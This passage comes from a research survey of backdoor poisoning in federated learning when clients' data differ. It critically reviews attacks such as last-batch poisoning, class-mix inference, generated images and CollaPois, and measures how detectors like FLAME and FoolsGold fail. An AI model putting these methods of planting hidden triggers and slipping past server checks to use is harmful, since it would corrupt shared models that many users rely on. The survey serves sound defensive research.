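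Comparing success rates across the columns would be misleading. *BackFed* lists Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the literature, along with different numbers of attackers and different ways of selecting them. It also points out that most papers ignore whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. In a model-poisoning attack, this greatly affects the success rate and how long the backdoor lasts, because it determines the overall share of poisoned data. An attacker who controls real phones would have different data on each one, and *BackFed*'s own tests assume this.

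## 2021: testing the attacks as clients' data become less alike

The attack papers of 2018 to 2020 use different datasets, numbers of attackers and ways of dividing the data, so comparing them cannot show how much a backdoor depends on clients having similar data. *Curse or Redemption?*, which Zawad, Ali and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, kept the attack the same and varied how similar the clients' data were. It opens by criticizing existing attacks for either assuming IID data or studying non-IID data only in simplified form, citing Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Bhagoji and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, whose DBA attack splits the trigger among several clients.

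Of the three, only Bhagoji and colleagues assumed IID data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a Dirichlet split and data from real Reddit users, but they had only one split per dataset and could not measure the split's effect, so "simplified" is fair. It is less fair to Xie and colleagues, who used four heterogeneous datasets and also ran their attack over a range of Dirichlet parameters. Among other papers of the period, Baruch and colleagues used IID data, Sun and colleagues used data from real writers, and *Attack of the Tails* combined Dirichlet splits and real users with one IID dataset. Two of these six papers used only IID clients.

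### An index of missing classes

To control how alike the clients were, Zawad and colleagues limited the number of classes each client could hold. They turned the limit into a Heterogeneity Index:

HI(c) = 1 − (c − 1) / (C − 1)

Here c is the largest number of classes a client may have and C is the number of classes in the dataset. With ten classes, a limit of three gives an index of 1 − 2/9 = 0.78, a limit of one gives 1, and no limit gives 0.

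The index is easy to read but coarse. On a dataset with two classes it can only be 0 or 1. The reported value of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 falls between the values for five classes (0.56) and six (0.44), so it must be rounded. The index also measures only which classes a client has, so an index of 0 does not mean the data are IID. In the tweet dataset below, the index is 0 even though each client is a real Twitter user with a personal vocabulary.

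| Dataset | Task | Clients (per round) | Training examples | Rounds | Index when held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 handwritten characters | 179 (17) | 49,644 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Sent140 | Positive or negative tweets | 50 (10) | 6,553 | 10 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in ten classes | 200 (20) | 50,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

FEMNIST and Sent140 come from the LEAF collection, but the experiments used data from only 179 of FEMNIST's 3,550 writers and 50 of Sent140's 660,120 Twitter users.

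The attack followed DBA. Malicious clients added the trigger to half the examples in each batch, the small group of examples used in one training step. For tweets, the trigger was a string of text. The malicious clients trained with the same settings as honest clients and, in the main experiments, did not scale their updates.

Half of the clients in every round were malicious, far more than most attacks assume. *Attack of the Tails* reports success with 0.5% to 1% of users, *BackFed* assumes 10%, and even Xie and colleagues' forced selection gave the attacker four clients in ten. In the one-parameter example used earlier to explain dilution, five malicious clients out of ten, each with an update of 1.00, would move the global model to 0.51 in a single round, past the threshold of 0.5 without any scaling. The guarantees behind Krum and the median also require an honest majority, so they would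 not apply here even with IID data.

Scaling by 5 or 10 probably helped so little in Zawad and colleagues' tests because half the updates were malicious. At that share, a factor of 2 is enough to replace the global model, and a larger one overshoots. We can therefore infer little from these results about an attacker who controls one phone in a thousand. But if a backdoor does badly even when half the updates are malicious, something other than dilution must be weakening it.

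### Success falls and becomes harder to predict

Zawad and colleagues raised the index from 0 to 1 and ran the attack ten times at each level, with a different mix of malicious data each time. As the index rose, the median attack success rate fell and the ten results varied more. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the class limit with Gaussian sampling, another way of making clients' data differ.

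Their explanation is overfitting. A client with few classes learns the features of those classes very strongly, and these can drown out the trigger.

Missing classes could produce the same pattern more directly. Suppose the attacker wants every triggered image classified as a bird, but the trigger works only on classes that the malicious clients trained on. If they hold four of the other nine classes, the success rate cannot exceed 44%. If another draw gives them eight, the limit is 89%. Skewed data would then lower the average success rate and widen its spread, even without overfitting.

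Xie and colleagues had run much the same attack and seen hardly any change between Dirichlet parameters of 0.08 and 10. Zawad and colleagues do not discuss the disagreement. One possible cause is how long the malicious clients trained. Xie and colleagues gave them six passes over their data on CIFAR-10, where honest clients made two, and ten on MNIST, where honest clients made one. They also waited until the model's accuracy had levelled off before attacking. In the 2021 tests every client, malicious or not, made a single pass, which leaves less time to learn the trigger from skewed data. I know of no test that varies training length and data split together, so this is a guess.

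The next experiment kept the honest clients' data fixed and varied the malicious clients' data across 25 mixes. Average success over 20 rounds of attack varied widely between mixes. The attackers' own data therefore affect the attack's success, separately from any effect of heterogeneity on the honest clients.

Zawad and colleagues then varied the number of malicious clients, the total number of poisoned examples and the data mix together. Adding attackers or poisoned examples did not reliably make the attack more successful, and the same was true of two other attacks they tried on images. They concluded that the malicious data mix matters more than either number, which contradicts almost all earlier work.

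The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the data mix matters. Adding attackers spread the same amount of poison over more clients, and the data mix changed from one combination to the next, which could hide a real effect of the number of attackers. In a 2026 comparison, Lian and colleagues kept the data and the server's selections the same and found that adding attackers raised the attack's success in every run.

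*BackFed* suggests why the data mix might matter more when several attackers cooperate. It tested Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, with malicious clients that shared one dataset and with malicious clients that each had their own. According to the paper, malicious clients with different data choose different parameters to avoid, so their updates point in different directions and overlap more with the parameters that honest clients use. Honest training then erases the backdoor more easily.

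### Poison in the last batch

So far, heterogeneity seems to help the defender, which is the "redemption" in Zawad and colleagues' title. The "curses" are ways for the attacker to regain the lost attack success.

Most attacks mix poisoned examples evenly through a client's local training. An experiment on FEMNIST compared this schedule, which poisoned 10% of the images in each of ten batches, with three others that poisoned 20% of the images in only the first, middle or last five batches. All four used the same number of poisoned images, and poisoning the last five batches worked best. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well as poisoning the last five, with 80% fewer poisoned images. Each batch held ten images, so this took about two poisoned images per client per round.

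Their explanation is that a network forgets what it learned early in local training as it trains on later clean batches, but retains what it learned just before the client sends its update. Attack success fell as the index rose under the even schedule. It fell much less under the last-batch schedule, whose advantage grew as clients became less alike.

This attack needs more control than ordinary data poisoning. The attacker must add bad pictures to a phone's storage and also decide the order in which the training program uses them, but does not need to edit the update or know anything about the server.

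Zawad and colleagues also found that it made little difference when in global training the attack took place, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that the model quickly forgets backdoors from very early rounds. The two results measure different things, because the success of a single attacker who appears once depends on how much honest training follows, while attackers who supply half of the updates in every round can replace whatever the model forgets.

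### Honest clients that look unusual

A server can use cosine similarity to compare the direction of each client's model with that of the previous global model, and reject client models that differ too much. Zawad and colleagues computed it for the last layer of the network, with attackers who poisoned only the last batch. As the heterogeneity index rose, honest clients' models became less similar to the global model, and at high levels they could look more unusual than malicious ones.

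This is good evidence against the check that Zawad and colleagues tested, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also used against their own attack. Zawad and colleagues cite FoolsGold as an example of the same idea, but this result does not test it. FoolsGold penalises clients for sending similar updates, so differences between clients' data should help it.

Later tests suggest that FoolsGold does badly anyway. In the *BackFed* tests on FEMNIST, divided by writer, a backdoor triggered by a fixed pixel pattern succeeded 98.3% of the time under FoolsGold and 65.2% under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the figures were 86.5% and 58.2%. Even with no attacker, FoolsGold reduced main-task accuracy on FEMNIST to 10.2%, against 74.8% with plain averaging.

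Two papers from 2025 tested several defences as clients' data became less alike. *Defending the Edge* (2025) ran Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2. The backdoor worked 89.3% of the time under MultiKrum, 68.5% under FoolsGold and 47.8% under DeepSight, which clusters updates to find suspicious ones. *FedBAP* (2025) used a *BadNets*-style trigger on the same dataset and found that most existing defences got much worse as the data moved away from IID. Each paper also proposes its own defence, which did far better, so the researchers had little reason to tune the competing methods carefully. The direction of the results still agrees with what Zawad and colleagues found.

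### The knowledge that came free with IID data

Why did some malicious data mixes work so much better than others? Zawad and colleagues found that the successful ones resembled the overall training data. They measured the resemblance with the chi-squared distance:

χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i

E_i is the share of class i in the whole training set, O_i is its share in the malicious data, and the sum runs over the classes. A distance of zero means the two datasets have the same class proportions. Attack success fell as the distance grew, and results varied less at short distances. An attack with fewer poisoned examples could beat one with more if its distance was shorter. Several other measures of distance between distributions worked equally well.

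These values illustrate the distance for a dataset of ten equally common classes. Each is a calculated average over random draws, with 500 images per client.

| Malicious data | Chi-squared distance |
|---|---|
| One client, IID split | 0.02 |
| Ten clients pooled, Dirichlet split with 0.9 on each class | 0.09 |
| One client, same Dirichlet split | 0.9 |
| One client with equal numbers from five classes | 1.0 |
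| One client with a single class | 9.0 |

An IID client's data already matches the overall distribution almost perfectly. Zawad and colleagues call this distribution a "public secret" when data is homogeneous, because any client can read it off its own data. When clients' data differ, an attacker doesn't know the overall class mix, and even if it learned the mix, it might not have the images to reproduce it.

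Earlier experiments had provided one or both of these. Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker had IID data, and Sun and colleagues gave their attacker a sample of all clients' digits even though the honest clients' data were heterogeneous.

The table also shows how an attacker can get the missing knowledge. The pooled data of ten randomly captured clients from the Dirichlet split is about ten times closer to the overall mix than one client's data. The clients would have to share their images, or at least their class counts, and be a random sample, because ten phones from one school might all have the same gaps.

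### Three defences and their costs

Zawad and colleagues proposed a defence against each curse. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The three groups of rows come from separate tests, so their baselines differ.

| Defence | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sent140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No server retraining | 96 | 76 | 100 |
| Server retrains every client's model | 21 | 26 | 36 |
| Client waits at least 10 rounds between selections | 87 | 83 | 100 |
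| At least 20 rounds | 16 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 50 rounds | 14 | 11 | 20 |
| Attacker believes the true class mix | 91 | 84 | 100 |
| Attacker believes a false mix, distance 0.5 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| False mix, distance 0.7 | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| False mix, distance 0.9 | 24 | 18 | 10 |

In the retraining defence, the server keeps its own IID dataset and trains each client's model on it before averaging, to remove a trigger learned in the last batch. The dataset was a tenth the size of the whole, which for CIFAR-10 is as much data as 20 of the 200 clients hold. Federated learning exists largely because the server does not have such data. The server must also see each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents, and run the extra training for every selected client in every round. The results do not include main-task accuracy, so the defence's effect on it is unknown.

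The waiting rule is meant to keep malicious clients apart so that the backdoor has time to fade. Attack success drops sharply when the wait rises from 10 to 20 rounds, but a 20-round wait does not fit the stated set-up. If 17 of 179 writers take part in each round and nobody may return for 20 rounds, only nine eligible writers remain after ten rounds. The CIFAR-10 experiment would run out of clients after exactly ten rounds, and training on Sent140 lasted only ten rounds. The server must have averaged fewer clients, skipped rounds or used a different federation, and any of these alone could have lowered attack success.

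If half of all clients are malicious, making each client wait 50 rounds between selections does not change the expected share of malicious clients in a round. The rule would also do almost nothing in a large phone deployment, because a phone picked once in 800 rounds already waits much longer than that.

The last defence is to mislead the attacker about the overall class mix. Zawad and colleagues simulated this by announcing a false mix, which the malicious clients then copied. The figures are the clearest evidence in the paper that matching the overall data matters, since success on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% to 33% at a distance of only 0.5. The main text reports a smaller average drop, from 80% to 46%, at a distance of about 0.8.

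It is fragile as a defence. The server has to know the true mix to hide it, and the attacker has to believe the announcement. An attacker with several clients could compare the announced mix with its own data. The defence also depends on secrecy, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had argued against.

### When fewer classes help the attacker

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) had reported the opposite effect. The paper is mainly about removing backdoors after training by pruning the network, but it includes a short test of how the data split affects the attack. Ten clients, one of them malicious, all took part in every round, and each held handwritten digits from three, five or seven classes. With three classes per client instead of seven, the main task took more rounds to learn and the backdoor took fewer. By the end of training, both main-task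 accuracy and attack success were above 98%.

They also found that the attacker had to scale its update more when clients' data were more alike, but they say this only in a remark and do not report the factor needed for each split. Here α is the factor by which the attacker multiplies its update, not the Dirichlet parameter, and it ranges from 1 to N, the number of clients. With N = 10, full model replacement would use a factor of 10, and in one of their tests with three classes per client they used a factor of 3.

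They say they use a smaller factor because honest updates do not cancel during training, although the derivation of model replacement assumes they do. This does not explain why more similar clients should need more scaling, but the task they chose may. The attacker wanted the model to classify images of one digit, such as a 9 with a few bright pixels, as another digit. On average, 2.7 of the nine honest clients hold 9s when each client has three classes, and 6.3 do when each has seven. When clients are more similar, more of the honest updates therefore train the model to classify 9s correctly, and the attacker has to counteract more of them.

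The same reasoning makes Wu and colleagues' result compatible with Zawad and colleagues'. A backdoor for one source class needs only images of that class, so an attacker with skewed data loses little and gains from gaps in the honest clients' data. A backdoor for every class needs varied images, which a client with skewed data lacks. The studies also differ in the number of attackers. A single attacker among ten clients must outweigh nine honest ones, so disagreement among those nine matters a great deal, while attackers who make up half the clients in a round depend more on the quality of their own data.

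### Later tests

Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) came closest to a replication in *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios*. They reused the Heterogeneity Index but changed the attacks, the network and the number of attackers. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and ten clients were selected per round. They tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 and the attack from *Attack of the Tails* that keeps the malicious model close to the global one on handwritten digits. Over ten runs at each level of the index, each with a different target class, attack success fell as the index rose.

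So the fall does not depend on half the clients being malicious. The test still favours the attacker, since at least one malicious client took part in every round, whereas a random draw would leave out all ten malicious clients about a third of the time. The paper also introduced its own attack for heterogeneous clients, in which the malicious client uses the global model to generate images of the classes it lacks. This raised success by 20% to 60% at extreme levels of the index, which supports the view that missing data limited the older attacks more than the honest clients' behaviour did.

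Other recent tests do not show the same fall. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) reports an attack that was about 5% more successful on average with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 than with IID data, and concludes that heterogeneity makes models more vulnerable. *BadPromptFL* (2025) studies clients that train only a short learned prompt for a large pretrained model, and success there stayed high at every Dirichlet parameter from 0.1 to 0.9. The pretrained model already recognises all the classes, which may be why an attacker with data from only a few of them is at less of a disadvantage.

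With a defence in place, the average attack success rate can rise as clients become less alike. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) tested a server that learns by trial and error how far to trust each client. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 44.2% with a Dirichlet parameter of 5 to 46.7% with 1 and 61.1% with 0.1, the most skewed split. Main-task accuracy was 67.1% on the least skewed split and 46.5% on the most skewed. Ordinary mistakes account for little of the gap in attack success. If they fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, they would give the attacker's label to about 4% of images on the least skewed split and 6% on the most skewed.

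The results on the most skewed split varied by 17 percentage points around their average, compared with four points on the other two splits. That variation was about as large as the whole rise in the average. Zawad and colleagues also found in 2021 that results varied more as the data became more skewed, although their average fell.

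## 2023–2026: attacks and defences for clients with unlike data

An attacker with IID data knows the overall class mix and has examples of every class. It can lose both when clients' data differ, which is probably why the backdoors in Zawad and colleagues' tests weakened as the data became more skewed. But a malicious update is also harder to spot when honest updates already differ. Attack papers since late 2022 describe ways to recover the missing knowledge or exploit the variation among honest updates. Defences have needed to distinguish malicious clients from honest ones with unusual data.

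### Estimating everyone's class mix

Model replacement works best near convergence, but a client cannot choose when the server selects it. Liu, Hu and Shu (2023), in *Facilitating Early-Stage Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning With Whole Population Distribution Inference*, tried to make a single early attack work by bringing convergence forward. Several compromised clients first act as accomplices and send no poisoned updates. They estimate the class mix of the whole federation and train honestly on data sets built to match it, which should help the global model converge sooner. When the server then selects a client that can send a backdoor, that client sends it in one scaled update.

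The estimate relies on each class pushing the model in its own typical direction. The change in the global model over one round is roughly a blend of these directions, weighted by how common each class is. The attacker uses its own images to work out each class's direction, then searches for the class shares that best reproduce the change it observed.

In an invented model with two parameters and two classes, training on cats alone moves the parameters by (1.0, 0.2) and training on dogs alone moves them by (0.1, 0.8). If the global model moved by (0.37, 0.62), the federation must hold about 30% cats and 70% dogs, since 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. A real model has far more parameters, which helps the attacker estimate the mix, but the attacker knows only roughly how each class moves them.

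Like *Neurotoxin*, the method needs two successive versions of the global model. It also needs images of every class, and Liu and colleagues allow an attacker who has none to use a public dataset. Public images are easy to find for handwritten digits but much harder to find for, say, hospital scans. The change between the two model versions also reflects only the clients that took part in that round.

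They tested the attack on MNIST with 100 clients, ten per round, under several degrees of skew and with balanced and unbalanced overall mixes. They report that it had a higher success rate than existing attacks and that its backdoor lasted longer, with and without defences, over the 20 rounds after injection. The preparatory phase would add little in an IID federation, because every client already trains on the right mix.

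### Generating the missing images

A malicious client that knows the class mix still needs images of the classes it lacks. Mei and colleagues had the client make them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The client has no real images of the missing classes to train a discriminator on, so it uses the global model in that role. The generator learns to produce images that the global model confidently assigns to a single class, that strongly activate the model's internal features, and that together cover all the classes with some variety. Earlier methods of this kind could only recreate near-identical images of a single class.

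The client also trains on a few falsely labelled generated images before it plants any backdoor, so that the next global model gives its generator better feedback. Unlike the accomplices in Liu and colleagues' attack, it therefore interferes with the shared model during preparation.

By default, each client held about half of the classes and the attacker scaled its update by 3. Mei and colleagues have in mind clients such as hospitals and banks, so their ten malicious clients out of 100 would be ten compromised institutions.

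Attackers could also use generated images to plant a narrower backdoor, in which the trigger works only on classes they pick. With one victim class, the success rate was 81% on digits, 78% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on faces from YouTube videos. With five, it fell to 74%, 65% and 59%. This version worked better as the data became more skewed, while the older attacks in the same paper worked worse. Two tools that inspect finished models detected every ordinary backdoor in ten trials, but the version with one victim class in at most 20% of trials.

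The paper did not test the attack against any server-side filter, on the grounds that few suit skewed data and that secure aggregation would disable them anyway. The experiments therefore show how well the attack plants a backdoor, but not whether a server comparing updates would have noticed it.

### Compromised clients that pull together

*Breaking Distributed Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings* (Yang, Shu and Jia, 2022) proposes a cooperative version of DBA for clients with unlike data, aimed at servers that check the direction of updates. The malicious clients combine the results of two separate training runs, then rotate and rescale their updates to blend in with the honest ones. With IID data and a model still learning, honest updates point in much the same direction, which leaves little room to blend in. Yang and colleagues report that the method is far stealthier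 than DBA and keeps a strong backdoor. DBA is a weak baseline, though, since three filters largely stopped it in the 2026 audit.

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, coordinate the attackers more tightly. In ordinary data poisoning, each malicious client trains on its own skewed data, so malicious updates scatter as much as honest ones. In their attack, CollaPois, the attacker pools the compromised clients' data, trains one backdoored model X on the pool, and gives X to all of them. Whenever the server selects a compromised client, the client sends

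ψ (X − G)

where G is the current global model and ψ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments. Model replacement sends the same difference once, multiplied by a large factor. CollaPois never scales it up and relies on repetition.

If 1% of the clients in each round are compromised and the server takes the full average, the global model covers about 0.95% of the remaining distance to X per round. It would get halfway in about 73 rounds if the honest updates cancelled exactly. In the one-parameter example, if X is 1, the backdoor works when the parameter is at least 0.5. If the honest clients share a push of 0.002 per round away from X, the parameter settles at about 0.79 and the backdoor works. With a shared push of 0.005, it settles at about 0.48 and the backdoor fails.

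By this arithmetic, scatter among honest updates should matter less than the paper suggests, because only their average opposes the attack, and that average need not shrink when the updates spread out. Scatter matters more when the server clips every update to the same length, because scattered honest updates then partly cancel while aligned malicious ones add up in full.

The paper's theorem covers this case of equal lengths. In the worst case, where the honest updates together oppose the attack, it puts the share of compromised clients needed at no less than

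(2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the angle, in radians, between an honest update and the direction opposite to the attack, and a and b are the limits of ψ. When honest updates directly oppose the attack (μ and σ both zero), the formula gives 51%, as expected. But the proof replaces the cosine with 1 − β²/2, which is inaccurate for large angles β. If every honest update were at 81 degrees, the formula would require no compromised clients, while the true cosine gives 14%. The shares tested, 0.1% to 1%, are also below the theorem's bound, as acknowledged in the appendix. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the attack than the theorem.

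The experiments used tweets divided among 5,600 clients and handwritten characters divided among 3,400, with Dirichlet parameters from 0.01 to 100 and 1% of clients sampled per round. With 1% of clients compromised, heterogeneity raised the average attack success rate by less than four points, from 79.9% at 100, which is close to IID, to 80.0% at 1 and 83.3% at 0.01. Under MetaFed, a personalised method in which clients adapt models to their own data, more skew made the attack slightly weaker.

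With only 0.5% of clients compromised, the attack's average success rate was 86.1% on the most affected quarter of honest clients. But Lai and colleagues chose that quarter partly by how often the attack succeeded on each client, which inflates the figure. They also report 7 compromised clients out of 3,400 at that level, although 0.5% of 3,400 is 17. The attack succeeded most often on clients whose class mix resembled the attacker's pooled data. In one test on handwriting, the success rate was 98.5% for the top 1% of clients and 31.6% for the bottom half.

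CollaPois uses a random ψ and a cap on length to keep malicious updates within the range of honest ones, and the two did not differ significantly in statistical tests. Under clipping, its success rate still reached 91.6%. Krum and a rule that reverses the step wherever too few clients agree reduced the attack's success, but they cut main-task accuracy by an average of 25% and 62%, respectively. CollaPois lost only about 1% of its success over 40 rounds, against 40% for model replacement. Its malicious clients keep sending malicious updates whenever the server selects them, so this result does not measure persistence after the attacker leaves.

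| Question | Class-mix inference (2023) | Generated images (2023) | CollaPois (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many clients? | Several accomplices, only a few able to send a backdoor | 10 of 100 | 0.1% to 1% of 3,400 or 5,600 |
| Sure to be selected? | No, the attack waits for selection | At least one in every round | No, sampled at random |
| Knowledge of the server | Its own weight in the average | Little beyond the global model | The model's structure |
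| Knowledge of other clients | Their combined class mix, inferred from the global model | None | None; it estimates the spread of honest updates from its own clients |
| Data | Its own, plus augmented or public images | Its own classes, plus generated images | The pooled data of all compromised clients |
| Timing | Early in training | Before convergence, after a phase of generating images | From the first round |

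All three attackers end up with something closer to an IID sample than one client's own data would give them.

### Planting a backdoor and hiding it

Studies reach different conclusions about whether heterogeneous client data helps the attacker, largely because some measure whether the backdoor gets into the model when the server accepts every update, while others measure whether a server that inspects updates can find the malicious ones.

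Suppose each update is the sum of a part common to all clients and an individual part of length s, and malicious updates also contain a backdoor part of length 1. If the individual and backdoor parts are all at right angles to one another, two honest updates are √(2s²) apart, and an honest and a malicious update are √(2s² + 1) apart.

| Individual part s | Distance between two honest updates | Distance from honest to malicious | Ratio |
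|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 1.06 |

A clustering algorithm can easily separate malicious clients from honest ones when the clients are alike. As they differ more, the gap between the two groups nearly closes, and an honest client can look more suspicious than the attacker. In the middle row, an honest client with an individual part of 1.5 would lie 1.80 from its peers, further out than the malicious client at 1.73, so a server that rejects the outlier would reject the honest client. If one client in ten is malicious, plain averaging puts a backdoor part of 0.10 into the global model in every row. Heterogeneity therefore makes the backdoor harder for the server to detect but does not change how much of it reaches the global model.

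*FedBAP* is a good test of this distinction because it ran the same attacks and defences on clients with IID data and clients with unlike data. Ten of its 100 clients were malicious, and ten clients were chosen at random each round. Half of the malicious clients' images carried a fixed pixel pattern. The table shows results in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Attack success is averaged over the last 20 of 200 rounds.

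| Server or client defence | Attack success, IID | Attack success, unlike data | Main task, IID | Main task, unlike data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.1 | 97.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| MultiKrum | 3.5 | 56.1 | 84.9 | 78.8 |
| FLAME | 3.5 | 93.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| FLTrust | 64.7 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 77.9 |
| Krum | 4.9 | 1.3 | 76.9 | 44.0 |
| FLIP | 10.3 | 4.4 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| *FedBAP*'s own defence | 2.2 | 1.6 | 90.6 | 90.0 |

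Without a defence, the data split hardly affected the attack's success. Under FLAME, the attack either failed or nearly always worked, depending on the split. Krum kept the backdoor out on unlike data only by producing a poor model.

The rest of the paper's tests mostly agree. Across nine combinations of attack, network and dataset with plain averaging, unlike data lowered success in five, left it at 100% in three and raised it by 0.3 points in one. The largest drop was from 83.9% to 60.2%, for the fixed pattern on the VGG-19 network. But unlike data did not always help attacks hide. On CIFAR-100, FLAME held the fixed pattern below 1% with either split. An attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor got past MultiKrum 97.1% of the time on IID CIFAR-10, but only 20.5% on unlike data. That attack is already built to hide, so it may not need the extra cover.

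It is unclear how skewed the non-IID data were. *FedBAP* gives a concentration parameter of 0.9 and says that 1.0 corresponds to IID data, which would be wrong for a Dirichlet split. The comparison between its two settings still holds, but the 93.4% figure is not reliable evidence about mild Dirichlet skew.

The difference between planting a backdoor and detecting one explains much of the earlier disagreement. Zawad and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues in their baseline tests, measured planting, and attack success fell as attackers held fewer classes. The server that learned how far to trust each client had to detect the attack, and average attack success rose as client data became more skewed. CollaPois largely avoids the planting problem by pooling data, and its success without a defence barely changed with skew.

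### Nine detectors

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, made the most systematic study of whether differences between clients' data help attackers hide. They ran DBA against nine defences that try to identify malicious clients before averaging. Each round used 25 of 100 clients, 30% of the clients were malicious, and each malicious client poisoned 20% of its data. They tested an IID split, clients with two or three classes, Dirichlet splits with parameters of 0.1 and 0.5, images with different amounts of noise, and unequal amounts of data. They counted a defence as successful if it kept attack success below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by at most 3%.

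| Defence | What it compares | Result with class skew |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Distances between whole updates | Fails at Dirichlet 0.1 (91.9% attack success) |
| FreqFed | Updates converted to frequencies | Fails at 0.1 (93.5%) |
| FLDetector | A client's update and the one its past updates predict | Fails at 0.1 (96.3%) |
| FLShield | Each model's loss on each class, measured on other clients' data | Fails at 0.1 and with two classes per client (above 93%) |
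| FoolsGold | Similarity of the last layer's updates | Fails (above 92%) |
| CrowdGuard | Outputs of the hidden layers | Fails (above 90%) |
| FL-Defender | Last-layer updates and their median | Fails (above 95%) |
| FLTrust | Each update and one the server trains itself | Fails (above 92%) |
| Multi-metrics | Summed distances to all other clients | Mostly fails (generally above 90%) |

Defences have trouble with unlike client data for different reasons. The last layer of a network depends heavily on which classes a client has, so defences that inspect it pick up the class mix as well as the backdoor. FLTrust works less well if the server's clean data differ from a client's. FLShield relies on backdoored models having higher losses, but an honest client with only two of ten classes also has high losses on the other eight. FLAME copes better because its clustering algorithm can leave clients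 outside every group, and it treats those clients as malicious. This catches attackers when the boundary between honest and malicious clients is unclear, but it may also exclude honest clients.

Detection was still difficult on some tasks even when the data split was IID. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images, nearly every defence failed in nearly every setting, and FLShield failed with IID clients. Defences also failed more often on larger networks.

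Stronger poisoning was often easier to detect. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20% of their data and succeeded at 40% and 50%. FLAME failed when malicious clients trained for one pass and succeeded when they trained for three or more. This fits the distance example, since a larger backdoor part stands out more against the same individual part. Attack and defence papers can therefore use settings that favour opposite sides, even when those settings were chosen in good faith.

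Noise in the images and differences in handwriting had little effect on the defences. The handwriting test was mild, however, because Ye and colleagues assigned writers to clients at random. With their default of 100 clients, each client would hold the work of more than 30 writers, which averages out much of the difference between writers.

In an extreme test, every honest client held a single class and the attacker used mislabelled rare inputs, as in *Attack of the Tails*. Honest and malicious clients alike then attach one label to all their data. Only the FoolsGold defence succeeded, because the malicious clients drew on the same rare images and sent similar updates, while the honest clients' updates differed. *BackFed* gives malicious clients different data, which may be one reason FoolsGold did so badly there.

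Ye and colleagues infer that every such defence fails beyond some degree of heterogeneity. On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working below a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4. Their evidence is good for the three defences they tested, on two image datasets, against one attack with 30% malicious clients. It supports less well their claim that a defence that cannot stop DBA will do even worse against newer attacks. For example, FoolsGold could more easily catch an attack whose clients all pull towards one model.

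They recommend personalised federated learning as a defence, because honest clients then keep part of the model private or retrain it on their own data. The CollaPois results make this less reassuring. In the most promising combination Lai and colleagues found, MetaFed with clipping or noise on handwriting data, more than 60% of honest clients still had the backdoor. They did not test keeping some layers private.

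### Training against the trigger

*FedBAP*'s defence changes how clients train instead of comparing them. Partway through training, each client searches for a small pattern that changes the global model's prediction, on the theory that a backdoor makes such a pattern unusually easy to find. The server averages the locations the clients found. Each client then adds a disruptive pattern to its own images at that location and trains on them with the correct labels, so the model learns to ignore that spot. FLIP, which also trains honest clients against reconstructed triggers, likewise held up on unlike data against the fixed pattern. A3FL's optimised trigger completely defeated FLIP on CIFAR-10 with either split.

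The method requires a lot of computation from clients. On CIFAR-10, they make about 1,000 passes over their data to find the location, 100 for each class, and another 100 to find the pattern. They then make ten passes per round in addition to the usual two. The extra training may explain part of the gain in main-task accuracy over plain averaging. In the tests that varied the share of malicious clients, the researchers also strengthened the defence by hand, tripling one setting for A3FL, but a server would not know in advance which attack it faced.

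### Five kinds of difference

In *Buffer is All You Need*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that defences had usually been tested on one or two kinds of heterogeneity. They tested on five: two ways of skewing the class mix, limiting each client to two classes, noisy images and unequal amounts of data. Their defence, FLBuff, is based on the idea that heterogeneity spreads honest clients a little in every direction, while a backdoor moves malicious clients a long way in one direction. If the server can keep a wide enough gap between the two groups, honest clients can spread without reaching the malicious ones.

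To separate honest clients from malicious ones, the server adds each update to the global model and records the second-to-last layer's outputs on a small auxiliary dataset. A separate network, trained on labelled examples of both kinds of client, learns to move the two groups apart. The server then counts how often each client is among the nearest half of another client's neighbours, and gives exponentially more weight to clients with higher counts. A client with a count of eight gets about 150 times the weight of one with a count of three, so an honest client with rare data can have almost as little influence as if the server had rejected it.

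With 20% of clients malicious, FLBuff kept attack success at or below 1.42% across four attacks, four datasets and all six splits, although its detector was trained only on IID data and one kind of attack. The reported success of about 1% on film reviews looks too low. A clean model in the same paper classifies 87.6% of the reviews correctly, so with two labels it should mistakenly give the attacker's label to roughly one in eight reviews of the other kind. The measure must somehow leave out these ordinary mistakes.

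The older defences also did far better here than elsewhere. The table collects results for FLAME on CIFAR-10.

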